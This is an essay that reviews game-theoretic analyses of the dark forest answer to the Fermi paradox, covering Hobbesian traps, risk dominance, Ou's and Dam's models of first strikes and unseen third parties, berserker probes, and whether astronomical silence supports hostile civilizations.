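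The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows directly from the payoffs it assumes. Let v be what the listener gains by removing Earth, k what it loses by striking and c what it gains from contact. The listener should strike only if v − k > c. Yasser's game sets k and c to zero and makes v positive, so striking is always the better choice. If v were 1, k were 0.5 and c were 1, the listener would reply instead. The payoffs also guarantee Earth's silence, because contact is worth nothing to Earth in the game and even a one in a trillion chance of an attack would be enough reason not to broadcast.

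The positive value of v is the hardest of these assumptions to justify. If v represents the danger from Earth, it should depend on how likely Earth is to attack, and it should be zero if Earth is certain to remain harmless. The argument is supposed to explain why peaceful civilizations would come to fear one another, but here the danger is an input. The listener also has no reason for suspicion, because it knows exactly what Earth wants. In the version where the listener moves first, Earth would gain by destroying a neighbour that had just decided to leave it alone, which looks more like greed or malice than fear.

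Naudé compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But a frightened civilization has a reason to attack only if it thinks the other side might attack.

### The Hobbesian trap

In a Hobbesian trap, two parties who would prefer peace attack because each fears that the other will. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that where no common power keeps people in check, distrust gives them a reason to strike first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a man with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar might prefer to leave quietly, and the man might be happy to let him. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

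Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that first contact could lead to such a trap. People who want to send messages to aliens generally assume that the two sides could learn to understand each other. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis doubt this because the two civilizations would have no shared context to start from. The philosopher W. V. Quine called translating a completely unknown language "radical translation". In his example, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "part of a rabbit", and pointing at more rabbits would not settle which. Linguists at least live on the same planet as the people they study and have the same kind of body. If civilizations can't reassure each other, and if advanced ones can easily build devastating weapons, each might attack out of fear.

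In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) explains that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis apply a two-player game from the Cold War to first contact, and that war is the game's "risk-dominant" equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. The invented payoffs below illustrate risk dominance. Each number is the payoff to the civilization making the choice on the left.

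| | The other stays peaceful | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay peaceful** | 3 | −10 |
| **Strike** | 2 | −5 |

If both stay peaceful, neither has a reason to change, because striking would reduce its payoff from 3 to 2. If both strike, neither has a reason to stop, because its payoff would fall from −5 to −10. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, but peace is much better for both sides. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game.

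Let r be the chance that the other side strikes. The expected payoffs are:

- staying peaceful: 3(1 − r) − 10r = 3 − 13r
- striking: 2(1 − r) − 5r = 2 − 7r

Striking is better when 2 − 7r > 3 − 13r, or r > 1/6. A civilization that wants peace should therefore attack if it thinks the other is more than about 17% likely to attack.

A choice is risk-dominant in a game like this if it is better when the other side is equally likely to strike or stay peaceful. At r = 1/2, staying peaceful is worth −3.5 and striking is worth −1.5, so striking is risk-dominant even though both sides would rather have peace.

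In 1993, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason for using even odds as the test, and Ou proves a version of it for the dark forest. Suppose each civilization has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs and strikes when its estimate is above some threshold. A civilization whose estimate falls exactly on the threshold can't tell whether the other's estimate is higher or lower, so it has to treat the other as equally likely to strike or wait. This leads both sides to the risk-dominant choice.

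A few hostile civilizations could also make the peaceful ones dangerous. Suppose 10% of civilizations strike everyone they meet. That is below the 17% threshold, so the rest can safely stay peaceful if they trust one another. But if 8% of the rest strike out of fear, the total chance of an attack rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 17.2%. That is above the threshold, so all the civilizations that would have stayed peaceful should strike too.

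This result depends on how much a civilization gains by striking first. If a civilization that stayed peaceful while the other struck lost 5.5 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from one in six to two in three, and peace would be risk-dominant. During the Cold War, John von Neumann, the mathematician behind the idea of self-copying probes, was among the Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. Later, both countries had missiles on submarines that would survive a surprise attack, so neither could expect to escape retaliation by striking first. They could also talk to each other, which Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis think civilizations from different planets might be unable to do.

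Attacking can itself be dangerous. *Leviathan* does not settle whether striking first is always rational. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* notes the objection that an attacker invites defensive violence and identifies herself as someone to eliminate. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that the likely presence of other, unseen civilizations could prevent the trap.

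### How much fear is enough

Extinction is far worse than the losses in the table, but an attacker who strikes first may be destroyed too, and both matter to the decision. If we only replaced −10 with −1,000,000, the threshold would fall from one in six to about one in a million, and almost any fear would seem to justify a first strike.

Ou's model includes that danger. Let q be the chance that a strike succeeds, which is the same for both sides. A civilization that waits dies if the other strikes and succeeds, which has probability rq. A civilization that strikes dies if its own attack fails and the return strike succeeds, which has probability (1 − q)q. If the strike itself costs very little, attacking is safer only when

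r > 1 − q.

If strikes succeed 90% of the time, a civilization should attack when it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the other will. That threshold rises to 70% if strikes succeed 30% of the time. Making extinction worse doesn't change either threshold, because the civilization risks extinction whether it attacks or waits. Including the loss from carrying out a strike, K, and the loss from extinction, M, raises the threshold slightly, to 1 − q + K/(qM), where q is the probability that a strike succeeds.

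Ou then considers where the fear comes from. Let p be the chance that the other civilization is already hostile, and γ the chance that it becomes a deadly threat before anyone can check. The combined threat is π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ). If p is 1% and γ is 5%, π is about 6%. This calculation assumes that a civilization that gains the power to destroy others will use it. Ou acknowledges that this is an extra assumption. It is a large one, because most of the 6% depends on it rather than on evidence about motive.

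Liu's chain of suspicion is supposed to increase this initial fear. An early version of Ou's article claimed that it always drives the fear to certainty. In that version, each round of reasoning adds the chance that a peaceful civilization will strike because of the fear in the previous round:

rₙ₊₁ = π + (1 − π)rₙ, starting from r₀ = π.

With π at 1%, the estimated chance of an attack reaches 64% after 100 further rounds and 99% after 500. Ou withdrew the claim in September 2026. The formula assumes that if civilizations think there is a 5% chance of an attack, exactly 5% of the peaceful ones will strike. Nothing in the axioms or the five conditions supports this assumption.

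The corrected version replaces rₙ with F(rₙ), the share of peaceful civilizations that would strike at that level of fear. If strikes succeed 90% of the time, all peaceful civilizations have a threshold of about 10%. When π is 6%, none of them reach it, so further reasoning leaves the fear at 6%. When π is 15%, all of them strike immediately. The fear could also stop in between. Suppose π is 5%, a fifth of peaceful civilizations strike at any fear above 4%, and the rest strike only above 50%. The chance of an attack rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24% and stays there.

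Even when the chain stops, striking may still be risk-dominant, meaning that it is the safer choice for a civilization that has no idea what the other will do. In Ou's model this happens when q > (1 − π)/2, provided the striker's losses from striking are small compared with extinction. If π is 10% and strikes succeed 70% of the time, peace is stable because π is below the 30% threshold. But striking is also risk-dominant, because 70% is above (1 − 0.1)/2, or 45%. If strikes usually fail, restraint is generally safer.

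The argument for hiding is less demanding. Ou calculates that a civilization should hide when

(increase in the chance of detection) × (increase in the risk of extinction once detected) × M

is greater than the benefits of contact plus the cost of hiding. If broadcasting makes detection 1 percentage point more likely, and detection adds 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction, broadcasting adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction. A civilization that puts survival far above everything else would not accept that risk in exchange for trade or knowledge. This holds even if most strikes fail and all peaceful civilizations show restraint, as long as some hostile ones exist.

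But contact might also help a civilization survive. Someone who detected us might warn us about a dangerous technology or help us after a disaster. Ou counts the benefits of contact separately from survival and makes them small compared with M, so they cannot outweigh a real increase in the risk of extinction if M is large enough. If detection were as likely to save a civilization as to destroy it, detection would not increase the risk of extinction, and the argument for hiding would fail.

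### When civilizations anticipate each other

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated civilizations that try to predict one another. Each has a position on a square map and a technology level that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off near 1. At level 0.5 it can observe and attack others within a tenth of the map's width, and above about 0.96 it can reach the whole map. At each step, one civilization can attack another, make itself harder to observe or do nothing. An attack destroys a weaker civilization within range. The civilizations see one another's technology imperfectly, so they can mistake a strong neighbour that hides well for a weak one.

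Civilizations in the simulation reason at different levels. A level-1 civilization assumes that the others act at random. A level-2 civilization assumes that the others are at level 1, so it tries to work out what they believe and how they will act on it. Every civilization loses 1 if it is destroyed. Kuusela and Roy also vary how much a civilization loses by attacking. They regard this loss as mainly moral, because they expect weapons to be cheap.

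Kuusela and Roy found that selfish civilizations, which don't care what happens to others, always created a warlike universe. Civilizations that would prefer not to destroy anyone could also attack first if they were unsure whether a growing neighbour would threaten them later. Kuusela and Roy conclude that reasoning about what others are thinking strengthens the Hobbesian trap.

This supports the claim that fear can make well-meaning civilizations attack, but the simulation makes attacking easier than it would probably be in space. Strikes arrive immediately and always destroy a weaker target, so the target has no time to overtake its attacker. The reasoning also starts from a frightening assumption about other civilizations. With three civilizations, each can hide, do nothing, attack one neighbour or attack the other, so one that picks at random chooses an attack half the time. Level-1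 civilizations expect their neighbours to behave this way, and level-2 civilizations expect their neighbours to fear this. It would be useful to know whether the trap is as strong when the reasoning starts from neighbours who usually do nothing.

Ou also ran simulations, and the results depend heavily on whether civilizations differ in strength. In one simulation of 100 civilizations, those that die are replaced by copies of survivors, with occasional changes in behaviour. A tenth of the civilizations are always hostile, and strikes succeed 70% of the time. In all twelve runs, the share that broadcast fell from 70% to 5% or less. But among civilizations that weren't always hostile, striking first almost disappeared, even though the formula makes it risk-dominant. The formula applies when two civilizations have found each other, whereas in the simulation the target usually didn't know about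 its attacker. The target therefore rarely posed a threat until a strike against it failed.

In Ou's other simulation, civilizations grow, learn from the attacks they see and use the formulas to decide what to do. Those that were not hostile by nature attacked 68% of the civilizations they found that were at least five times weaker, 1% of those of similar strength and none that were stronger. Attacks were just as common when Ou removed all the hostile civilizations. Strong civilizations attacked weak ones because the attack would almost certainly succeed and the weak could do little in return.

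This is probably the best illustration of hostility without malice, but it requires that attackers lose very little by striking. In the main runs, the penalty for striking was only 0.05% of the penalty for extinction. When Ou raised it to 5%, civilizations struck only about 1% of those they found. When all civilizations had the same fixed strength, nobody struck first, and 87% of new civilizations survived their first 100 steps, compared with 13% in the main runs. Humanity would presumably be one of the weak newcomers, so our safety would depend more on what others stood to lose by destroying us than on whether they liked us.

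### Civilizations moving near the speed of light

A civilization whose clocks ran slowly would also see its rivals develop very quickly. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, imagine a civilization that lives on ships travelling at close to the speed of light. Time passes more slowly on a fast ship, so its crew could cross the Galaxy within a lifetime. Normally they would return to find that everyone they knew at home had died thousands of years earlier. But if the whole civilization travelled this way and coordinated its journeys, its members could meet again.

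At speed v, time on a ship slows by a factor of

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 99.9999995% of light speed, γ is 10,000. Humans took roughly 10,000 years to go from hunting and gathering to sending the Voyager probes out of the solar system. On a ship at that speed, only about one year would pass. A technological explosion therefore doesn't require unusually fast progress, because ordinary progress would look explosive to the crew.

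Such ships would also be easy to destroy. If one hit a stationary 100-kilogram object, the collision would release about 10²³ joules, roughly as much as the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The ship could hardly dodge, because it could move less than 50,000 kilometres sideways in a year of the Galaxy's time without crushing its crew. An enemy would only have to scatter heavy objects along its path. Reiss and Feng think this gives fast-moving civilizations a strong motive to hide, or to send out berserkers to destroy potential enemies before they become dangerous.

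The crew could reduce the danger by changing course unpredictably, because an enemy would have to know the ship's path in advance. Hiding might be harder, because accelerating one of the larger ships would take up to 10²² watts, about a billion times the power humanity uses. An ambush that killed one crew would not necessarily threaten a civilization with thousands of ships.

Although little time would pass aboard the ships, the travellers could still find out whether a new civilization is dangerous by leaving machines near inhabited planets, where time would pass at the normal rate. Those machines would have the full 10,000 years to watch a species develop, and could warn the ships to avoid it. Reiss and Feng suggest that travellers would want automatic systems to deal with threats while they were away. Their argument gives a fast-moving civilization a good reason to build such systems,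 but the builders would still have to decide whether the systems should watch young civilizations or destroy them.

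## How unseen third parties change the decision to strike

In the two-player Hobbesian trap, a civilization that strikes first has only its target to fear. If neither side knows whether a third civilization is nearby, both must also consider that one might punish the attacker, destroy the target itself or help either side.

### Deterrence by undetected witnesses

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, asked whether a rational civilization would destroy another merely because it might become dangerous. The title refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering a devastating reply. In 1954, a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a proposal to start a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. Supporters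 of preventive war reasoned that war was inevitable and would be worse if it came later. Korhonen calls this reasoning mathematically sound, but it holds only if the danger persists. If the chance of war were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total chance of war would never exceed 2%.

Fear of retaliation helped to prevent such an attack, and Korhonen thinks it should also restrain civilizations in space. A civilization gains no security by destroying a target that could never harm it, and it risks retaliation if the target could. This argument doesn't cover an attacker that is safe today but expects its target to catch up, but Korhonen thinks the attack would probably arrive too late. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, so at least 400 years would pass between the target's first signals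 and the arrival of a weapon. With 100,000 civilizations, the delay would be nearly 900 years. Korhonen expects humanity to need only 100 to 200 years to gain a permanent foothold in space, where some people might survive an attack on Earth.

Survivors would know that somebody had tried to exterminate them. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people could grow to seven billion in little more than 700 years at 1% a year. This is a mistake, because growth at 1% would take about 1,400 years, and 700 years would require about 2%. But in either case, an attacker that planned to be safe for millions of years would have failed. It could leave machines behind to hunt for survivors, but this would make the operation longer and more complicated.

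Even a perfect attack might reveal the attacker, as Kent also noted, and any witnesses would have reason to destroy it before it attacked them too. Korhonen points out that the witnesses could be colonies founded by the victims, or even by the attacker's own species. If civilizations are far apart, the target has time to spread and arm itself before the attack arrives, but if they are close together, more of them are likely to see it. The apparently primitive target might also be a decoy that an advanced civilization built to make hostile neighbours reveal themselves.

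Korhonen sums up the attacker's problem in one equation:

chance of punishment = 1 − (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)

P₁ is the chance that the attacker has identified all the essential targets, P₂ that it hits them hard enough, P₃ that this permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and P₄ that no other civilization is able and willing to step in. If each is 95%, the chance of punishment is 18.5%. If each is 90%, it is 34%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the attacker would need to be about 99.75% sure of each. For comparison, Korhonen notes that the ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the country's population, and that some strategists think the ability to destroy any ten cities is enough to deter an attack.

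The percentages are only illustrations, and nobody could measure the last one. The equation also leaves out the danger of waiting, which *Dark Forest Theory* includes in its model. If q is the chance that a strike succeeds and r is the chance that the other side will strike, waiting carries a risk of rq and striking a risk of (1 − q)q. A witness that might destroy whoever strikes first adds a further risk, t, to striking. If q is 90% and r is 20%, waiting has an 18% risk and striking has a 9% risk plus t, so waiting is safer if t is more than 9%. If the other side is certain to attack, t has to be more than q², or 81%. Witnesses can therefore restrain a moderately fearful civilization much more easily than one that is sure it will be attacked.

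A witness that attacked would also risk exposing itself. Korhonen replies that fighting a proven aggressor, which has already shown what it can do, carries a different kind of risk from attacking a stranger. In *The Dark Forest Rule*, Yu et al. (2015) revise Liu's rule in response to the same danger. They keep the advice to hide but drop the advice to attack, because more advanced civilizations might come looking for the attacker.

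### What one neighbour would tell us

Jebari and Asker argue that finding another civilization nearby would suggest that many others exist that we have not observed. Since none of them has attacked us, something may be preventing such attacks. If humanity and its neighbour both reasoned this way, each would think the other unlikely to attack, and neither would need to strike out of fear.

Finding one civilization near us would be strong evidence that the Galaxy contains many. There are roughly 1,500 stars within 50 light years of the Sun. If one star in 10,000 had a civilization, there would be a 14% chance of finding at least one among them. If only one star in 10 billion did, the chance would be about 1 in 7 million. A discovery would therefore favour the higher frequency by a factor of nearly a million. The main exception is a neighbour that shares our origin, for example because rocks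 carried microbes from one planetary system to the other. Finding a related civilization would be little evidence about the rest of the Galaxy.

Our survival is weak evidence that something restrains these civilizations. Humans have sent out detectable radio signals for only about a century, so even a responding attack at nearly the speed of light could have reached us only from within about 50 light years. We also could not have observed our own extinction. The neighbour's survival would be better evidence. If it had broadcast openly for 10,000 years in a crowded region without being destroyed, hunters would probably be rare or cautious.

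Jebari and Asker do not identify the mechanism, and the conclusion depends on it. If attackers fear punishment by witnesses, the same fear should restrain our neighbour. But if civilizations leave one another alone only because they are all well hidden, two that have just met lose that protection. The argument could still succeed without making peace certain, because in the stag hunt described earlier it would be enough for both sides to put the chance of attack below 17%.

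### Dam's open roster

Dam asks how far facts about a known neighbour can settle the decision to strike when nobody knows who else is there. Of the sixteen treatments of this decision that Dam examines in the preprint, ten assume a fixed and known set of players. The other six include unseen agents, but only in simulations, informal arguments, or games where strikes and replies arrive instantly.

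Dam acknowledges that the sixteen are not a representative sample. Seven come from theories of conflict on Earth, and all of these assume known players. Of the nine about civilizations in space, only three make that assumption throughout, including the work of Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis and of Kuusela and Roy. The assumption is usually reasonable on Earth, because governments know which other states exist, but much less so in space, where a civilization cannot be sure it has found everyone nearby.

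In Dam's model, an agent, V, has located another, U. V can strike U in every step until U is gone, collaborate with it, or do neither. V wants only to survive, so it values each option by the expected number of steps that begin with V still existing. Nobody attacks V in the first step, and every action takes effect at the start of the following step. Unseen agents may attack V, strike U or help V survive, either in response to V's choice or regardless of it. Dam calls the roster of agents "open" because no agent knows that its list of the others is complete.

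Suppose that one course would give V more time than another if no unseen agent acted. Dam proves that it still gives V more expected time, whatever else V believes, as long as V thinks the chance of an unseen agent acting is no more than

w = m/(m + a(n − 1)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- w is the threshold, the highest chance of an unseen agent acting at which the better course is sure to stay better in expectation.
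- m is the number of extra steps V expects from the better course if no unseen agent acts.
- a is the chance that V gets through a step in which nobody attacks or helps it.
- n is the number of steps after the first. It must be at least 2.

The proof bounds the number of steps V can expect to exist under any course not known to be fatal. V exists at the start of the first step and reaches the second with probability a, so it can expect more than 1 + a steps. Even with perfect help from then on, it cannot expect more than 1 + a + a(n − 1). Unseen agents can therefore put the other course ahead by at most a(n − 1). If they act with probability w, the better course keeps an expected lead of at least (1 − w)m − wa(n − 1). This lower bound reaches zero at the threshold.

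Dam's main example is a known aggressor, U, that attacks V in every step after the first. V has a 90% chance of getting through a step without an attack (a = 0.9). Each of U's attacks has a 99% chance of destroying V (h = 0.99), and each of V's strikes has a 90% chance of destroying U (s = 0.9). The example covers the first step, when V exists, and two later steps. V has a 0.9 chance of reaching the second step. Its chance of reaching the third is about 0.73 if it strikes, because U is probably dead by then, but only 0.008 if it does neither. Striking therefore gives 2.63 expected steps and doing neither gives 1.91. The difference, m, is 0.722, so the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445.

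Unseen agents could make striking the worse choice for V, even though V knows that U will attack. They might destroy U in the first step whatever V does, and then protect V if it has held back or kill it if it has struck. In that world, striking gives V about 1.9 steps and doing neither gives almost 2.8. If V thinks this world is as likely as one in which no unseen agent acts, it should expect about 2.27 steps from striking and 2.35 from doing neither.

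The threshold falls to 0.398 with six later steps and to 0.039 with two hundred. Striking gains V only about 7.3 steps, however long the period is, because V has a 10% chance of dying in each step even when nobody attacks. Perfect protection could give it about 179 more steps over a period of two hundred.

The threshold is always below one half. If V thinks there is an even chance that an unseen agent will act, facts about U alone cannot show which course is best, because for any course V might choose, a different one would be better under some belief about the unseen agents. The only exception is when V knows that every course but one would destroy V.

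### What the threshold depends on

Dam's result favors neither striking nor restraint. When the probability is above the threshold, V also needs a view about what the unseen agents would do, though the course that looks better when V considers only U may still be right. If V thinks the unseen agents would behave the same way whatever it did, it should still strike the known aggressor. An argument for collaborating with U is also incomplete if it ignores everyone else who might respond.

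The steep fall over long periods depends on helpers of unlimited power, who can make V almost certain to survive. Without any helpers, Dam's threshold for striking the aggressor is 0.471 over two later steps, 0.473 over six and 0.474 over two hundred. If helpers could raise V's chance of surviving a step from 90% to at most 95%, Dam's formula for weaker help would give a threshold of about 0.30 over two hundred steps, compared with 0.039 for unlimited helpers. Peace benefits even more when there are no helpers. Suppose U is a reliable partner whose collaboration would make V certain to survive each later step. Over sixty later steps, the threshold for collaborating instead of neither striking nor collaborating is 0.459 with unlimited helpers and 0.85 without them.

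The threshold also depends on how quickly unseen agents can respond. In the example with six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.453, 0.525, 0.623 and 0.768 if the earliest response takes effect one, two, three or four steps later. Dam does not let V rely on such a delay, because V can never be certain that nobody is hiding nearby. This is reasonable as a claim about what V can know, but V does not need certainty to decide, and a civilization that had carefully searched the surrounding space could give a fast response a low probability.

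Dam makes survival V's only aim because "survival is the only assumption one can make about agents that have survived". But an agent can survive for a long time while wanting something else more. The Caretaker described earlier would give up its own existence to protect its monument. A civilization that thought extermination was wrong might accept a shorter expected life rather than exterminate others. Such agents can't choose the best course just by comparing how many steps they expect to survive, even if they know exactly who else is there.

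The proof also treats all motives of unseen agents alike, however strange. V could reverse the case for striking by imagining watchers that protect peaceful civilizations and punish attackers, similar to the enforcers that Sagan and Newman proposed. Reversing the case for restraint would require watchers that reward attacks or punish peaceful behaviour. Many people would find the protectors more plausible. V could reach a firmer conclusion than the threshold allows if it had good evidence that they are, but that evidence would have to concern the motives of agents it has never observed. Dam assumes that some agents may want to help others and does not model why.

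### How a weak attacker can keep away a strong one

Dam shows that a strike can reduce the danger from unseen agents, even though it may reveal the striker's position. The strike can reveal V to a weak attacker, whose presence can then lead a strong one to go elsewhere. Dam calls this displacement.

In Dam's example, two hostile agents, A and B, each have a single attack and want to destroy as much as they can. B already knows where V is and has a 99% chance of destroying it. A has only a 10% chance and finds V only if V reveals itself by striking. B could instead attack another target, with an expected value of 0.847 if destroying V is worth 1.

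If V does neither, it has a 90% chance of still existing when B's attack arrives. Attacking V is then worth 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891, to B, which is more than 0.847, so B attacks. If V strikes U, A finds V and attacks just before B can. Because V might already be dead when B's attack arrives, the expected value of attacking it falls to 0.803, and B uses its attack elsewhere. Over seven steps, V survives an expected 1.97 steps if it does neither and 4.87 if it strikes, although U was no danger and V threatens neither A nor B.

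Ecologists have observed a similar effect, in which prey become safer when their predators interfere with one another. But Dam's example works only if B's other target is worth between 0.803 and 0.891. B would attack V in both cases if that target were worth less, and in neither if it were worth more. B also has to choose before it can see whether A has succeeded, and it has little reason to wait because it has a 50% chance of losing its own attack in each step. A patient hunter could wait and attack V if A failed.

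A civilization could hardly plan for this, since it would have to know the strength, position and alternatives of two agents it hadn't detected. Displacement shows only that unseen agents can become less dangerous after a strike without fearing the striker. Dam's proof also applies to collaboration, so a peaceful approach to U could benefit from the same effect.

### Hunters who wait for one another

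The presence of other hunters can also protect a target, because each may leave the attack to someone else. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses this possibility in one of several games based on Liu's novels. A civilization and N others have discovered a planet that they all want destroyed, and each can destroy it anonymously. Each gains v if anyone does so, but whoever attacks loses c. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, because everyone would prefer somebody else to volunteer.

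If everyone follows the same strategy, each civilization attacks with a probability that makes attacking and waiting equally good. Attacking always gives v − c. Waiting gives v if at least one other civilization attacks, and nothing otherwise. These are equal when the chance that nobody else attacks is c/v. In a large group, one civilization's decision barely changes the chance that someone attacks, so that chance approaches 1 − c/v. If c is a tenth of v and there are only two civilizations, each attacks 90% of the time and the planet survives 1% of the time. With a thousand, each attacks only about 0.23% of the time, but the planet still has only about a 10% chance of surviving.

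The same reasoning applies to Korhonen's witnesses, who might each prefer somebody else to punish an aggressor. If each would lose more by punishing the aggressor than it would gain from the punishment, nobody acts, however many are watching. If each would lose a tenth of what it would gain, a thousand witnesses punish the aggressor about 90% of the time, slightly less often than two would. Adding witnesses therefore does not increase deterrence if they are all alike. It might if they differ, because a larger group is more likely to include one that can punish the aggressor at little risk to itself.

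Navarro and Pereau's survival game involves two known civilizations, Earth and the novels' invaders from the planet Trisolaris, both aware that others may exist. Revealing a position invites destruction by the other civilization or by an unknown one, so hiding is the better choice. As in Yasser's game, the payoffs determine the result. The unknown destroyer acts at once, without considering risks to itself. If it had to consider whether the exposed civilization was a decoy, or who might see its attack, exposure would be less certain to lead to destruction.

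In Navarro and Pereau's deterrence game, Earth protects itself by threatening to expose its enemy to unseen civilizations. At the end of *The Dark Forest*, Luo Ji stops the invasion by threatening to broadcast the location of Trisolaris. The broadcast would also expose Earth, and the game assumes that unseen civilizations would then destroy both planets. Earth can therefore deter a much stronger enemy that it cannot damage directly, as long as both sides believe that these civilizations exist and the enemy believes that Earth would carry out a threat that destroys Earth too. In the next novel, *Death's End* (2010), control of the broadcast passes to someone the Trisolarans expect not to use it, and they attack immediately.

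## Testing hostile intelligences against the silent sky

If civilizations hide from, attack or deter one another, astronomers should be able to look for the results. A hostile intelligence that explains cosmic silence has to meet three conditions:

1. It stops nearly every civilization before visible expansion, the kind of spread through space that distant observers would notice.
2. Neither its attacks nor the intelligence itself leaves a trace that astronomers would have found by now.
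3. It has allowed humans to evolve and to survive until today.

Each condition is fairly easy to meet alone, but meeting them all together is hard, because an intelligence thorough enough to catch everyone should have found Earth long ago, and one strong enough to police a galaxy could also rebuild it in ways we would see.

### What astronomers have ruled out

Some kinds of silence are much better evidence than others. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) collect estimates of how far away a civilization like ours would be detectable. Instruments could pick up humanity's ordinary radiation from about 60 light years away, and a deliberate beam such as the Arecibo message from somewhere between 100 and 4,800 light years. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so radio searches have covered very little of it. Searches for huge engineering projects reach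 much further. One survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight.

Sandberg and colleagues calculate how much each observation should change an initial 52% belief that we are alone in the Galaxy.

| Observation | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy |
|---|---|
| None yet | 52% |
| No civilization around 1,000 stars | 53% |
| No civilization within 60 light years | 57% |
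| No galaxy-wide engineering in 100,000 galaxies | 66% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% |

The absence of settlers matters far more than radio silence. A theory that explains only why nobody transmits therefore leaves the best evidence unexplained.

The first condition, stopping nearly everyone, means that evidence of a greater risk can make a danger a worse candidate for the Great Filter. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on existential risk, argues this in *The Great Filter isn't magic either* (2017). Suppose experts put the risk of a civilization-ending nuclear war at 10%, and a careful study with excellent data raises it to 20%. Nuclear war becomes a worse candidate because the filter requires a risk of something like 99.99%, and good data leave little room for the estimate to rise that far. A study that lowered the risk to 5% by finding that earlier work had missed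 important facts would make nuclear war a better candidate, because other important facts might be missing too.

On this reasoning, anyone searching for a filter ahead of us should consider the dangers people understand least, which include hostile alien intelligences. Our ignorance about them means we can't rule them out, but it gives us no reason to think they exist.

### Berserkers that have spared Earth

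A single successful launch could fill the Galaxy with berserkers, machines that destroy all the life they find, so they could stop every other civilization without any coincidence. Why life on Earth has survived is harder to explain. The oxygen in our atmosphere has been a sign of life for hundreds of millions of years, and berserkers would have had that long to act on it.

The machines might instead wait until a species starts using radio. They would then have to strike before it has colonies that could survive the attack, which may give them only a few centuries. To respond in time, they would need a station in or near almost every planetary system, including ours, as the Sagan–Newman enforcer would.

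In *Don't fear the Filter*, Alexander (2014) argues that people who worry about alien exterminators underestimate how capable such aliens would be. A billion-year-old superintelligence would not need a radio message to find us, because it would have noticed life on Earth long before humans evolved. It would also have nothing to fear from a young civilization. If it has known about us all along and left us alone, Alexander thinks it probably has something like a moral reason, which might continue to protect us.

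This last step is the weakest. Lane's watchers, which study a planet until its inhabitants become too advanced, would also have left us alone until now. Alexander's point about detection is more convincing. It makes it hard to believe that a powerful berserker exists but hasn't noticed us, which leaves the possibility that one has noticed us and is waiting.

A comment on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 post on LessWrong, describes such a berserker. The first lasting civilization in the Galaxy arose millions of years before the second and wanted to preserve what it found. It buried outposts deep in the crust of every planet, and these destroy any civilization that becomes both able and inclined to convert the Galaxy to its own use. The outposts meet all three conditions because they are everywhere, hidden, and inactive until a species is ready to expand. But the story fits the evidence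 so well because the commenter chose each detail to match an observation.

The destroyers also need a reason to hide. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that the masters of a galaxy would have many valuable uses for its stars, and that we could see most of those uses. Unless hiding is worth giving up such projects, seeing none of them is evidence that the destroyers do not exist. Preservationists might want to leave the stars alone, but assuming this adds a very specific motive to an already detailed story.

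Another possibility is that the machines exist but have not reached us yet. Kipping's model suggests this would be a remarkable coincidence. Centauri Dreams explains that a universe half full of self-copying probes is close to a tipping point, and a modest change in the model's parameters fills 99.9% of it. Long-lasting untouched regions are likely only if launches are extremely rare, about one per billion years for every 10²⁰ stars by Kipping's figure. At that rate, the rarity of the builders is the main explanation for the silence.

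### Hiding from telescopes

If every civilization hides, the sky can be silent without any of them destroying another, and human survival needs no special explanation. But they would all have to give up visible expansion as well as radio, and fear may not be enough to make them do that. A frightened civilization might avoid founding colonies because they would make it easier to find, or it might found as many as possible so that some would survive an attack.

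In his Noahpinion essay on the dark forest, the economist Noah Smith doubts that hiding would work. Space is mostly transparent, so hunters could look for civilizations without waiting for a message. Smith calculates that seeing details 1 centimetre across on a planet 10 light years away would take an array of telescopes as wide as Saturn's orbit, which he does not expect anyone to build. But by the same calculation, an array a few thousand kilometres wide could distinguish features 10 kilometres across, if it collected enough light. Hunters could also send probes. Smith concludes that if the dark forest argument were right, the most advanced civilizations would examine every star and destroy whatever they found. Since humans are still here, this probably isn't happening.

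A defender of the argument can appeal to the delay of light. A telescope 1,000 light years away would now show Earth as it was in about 1026, with farms but no electric lights. Hunters at that distance could know that Earth has life without knowing that it has technology. The delay helps the argument only if hunters spare planets that have life but no technology. If they attack because of what a species might become, as in Liu's novel, they have little reason to wait for signs of technology.

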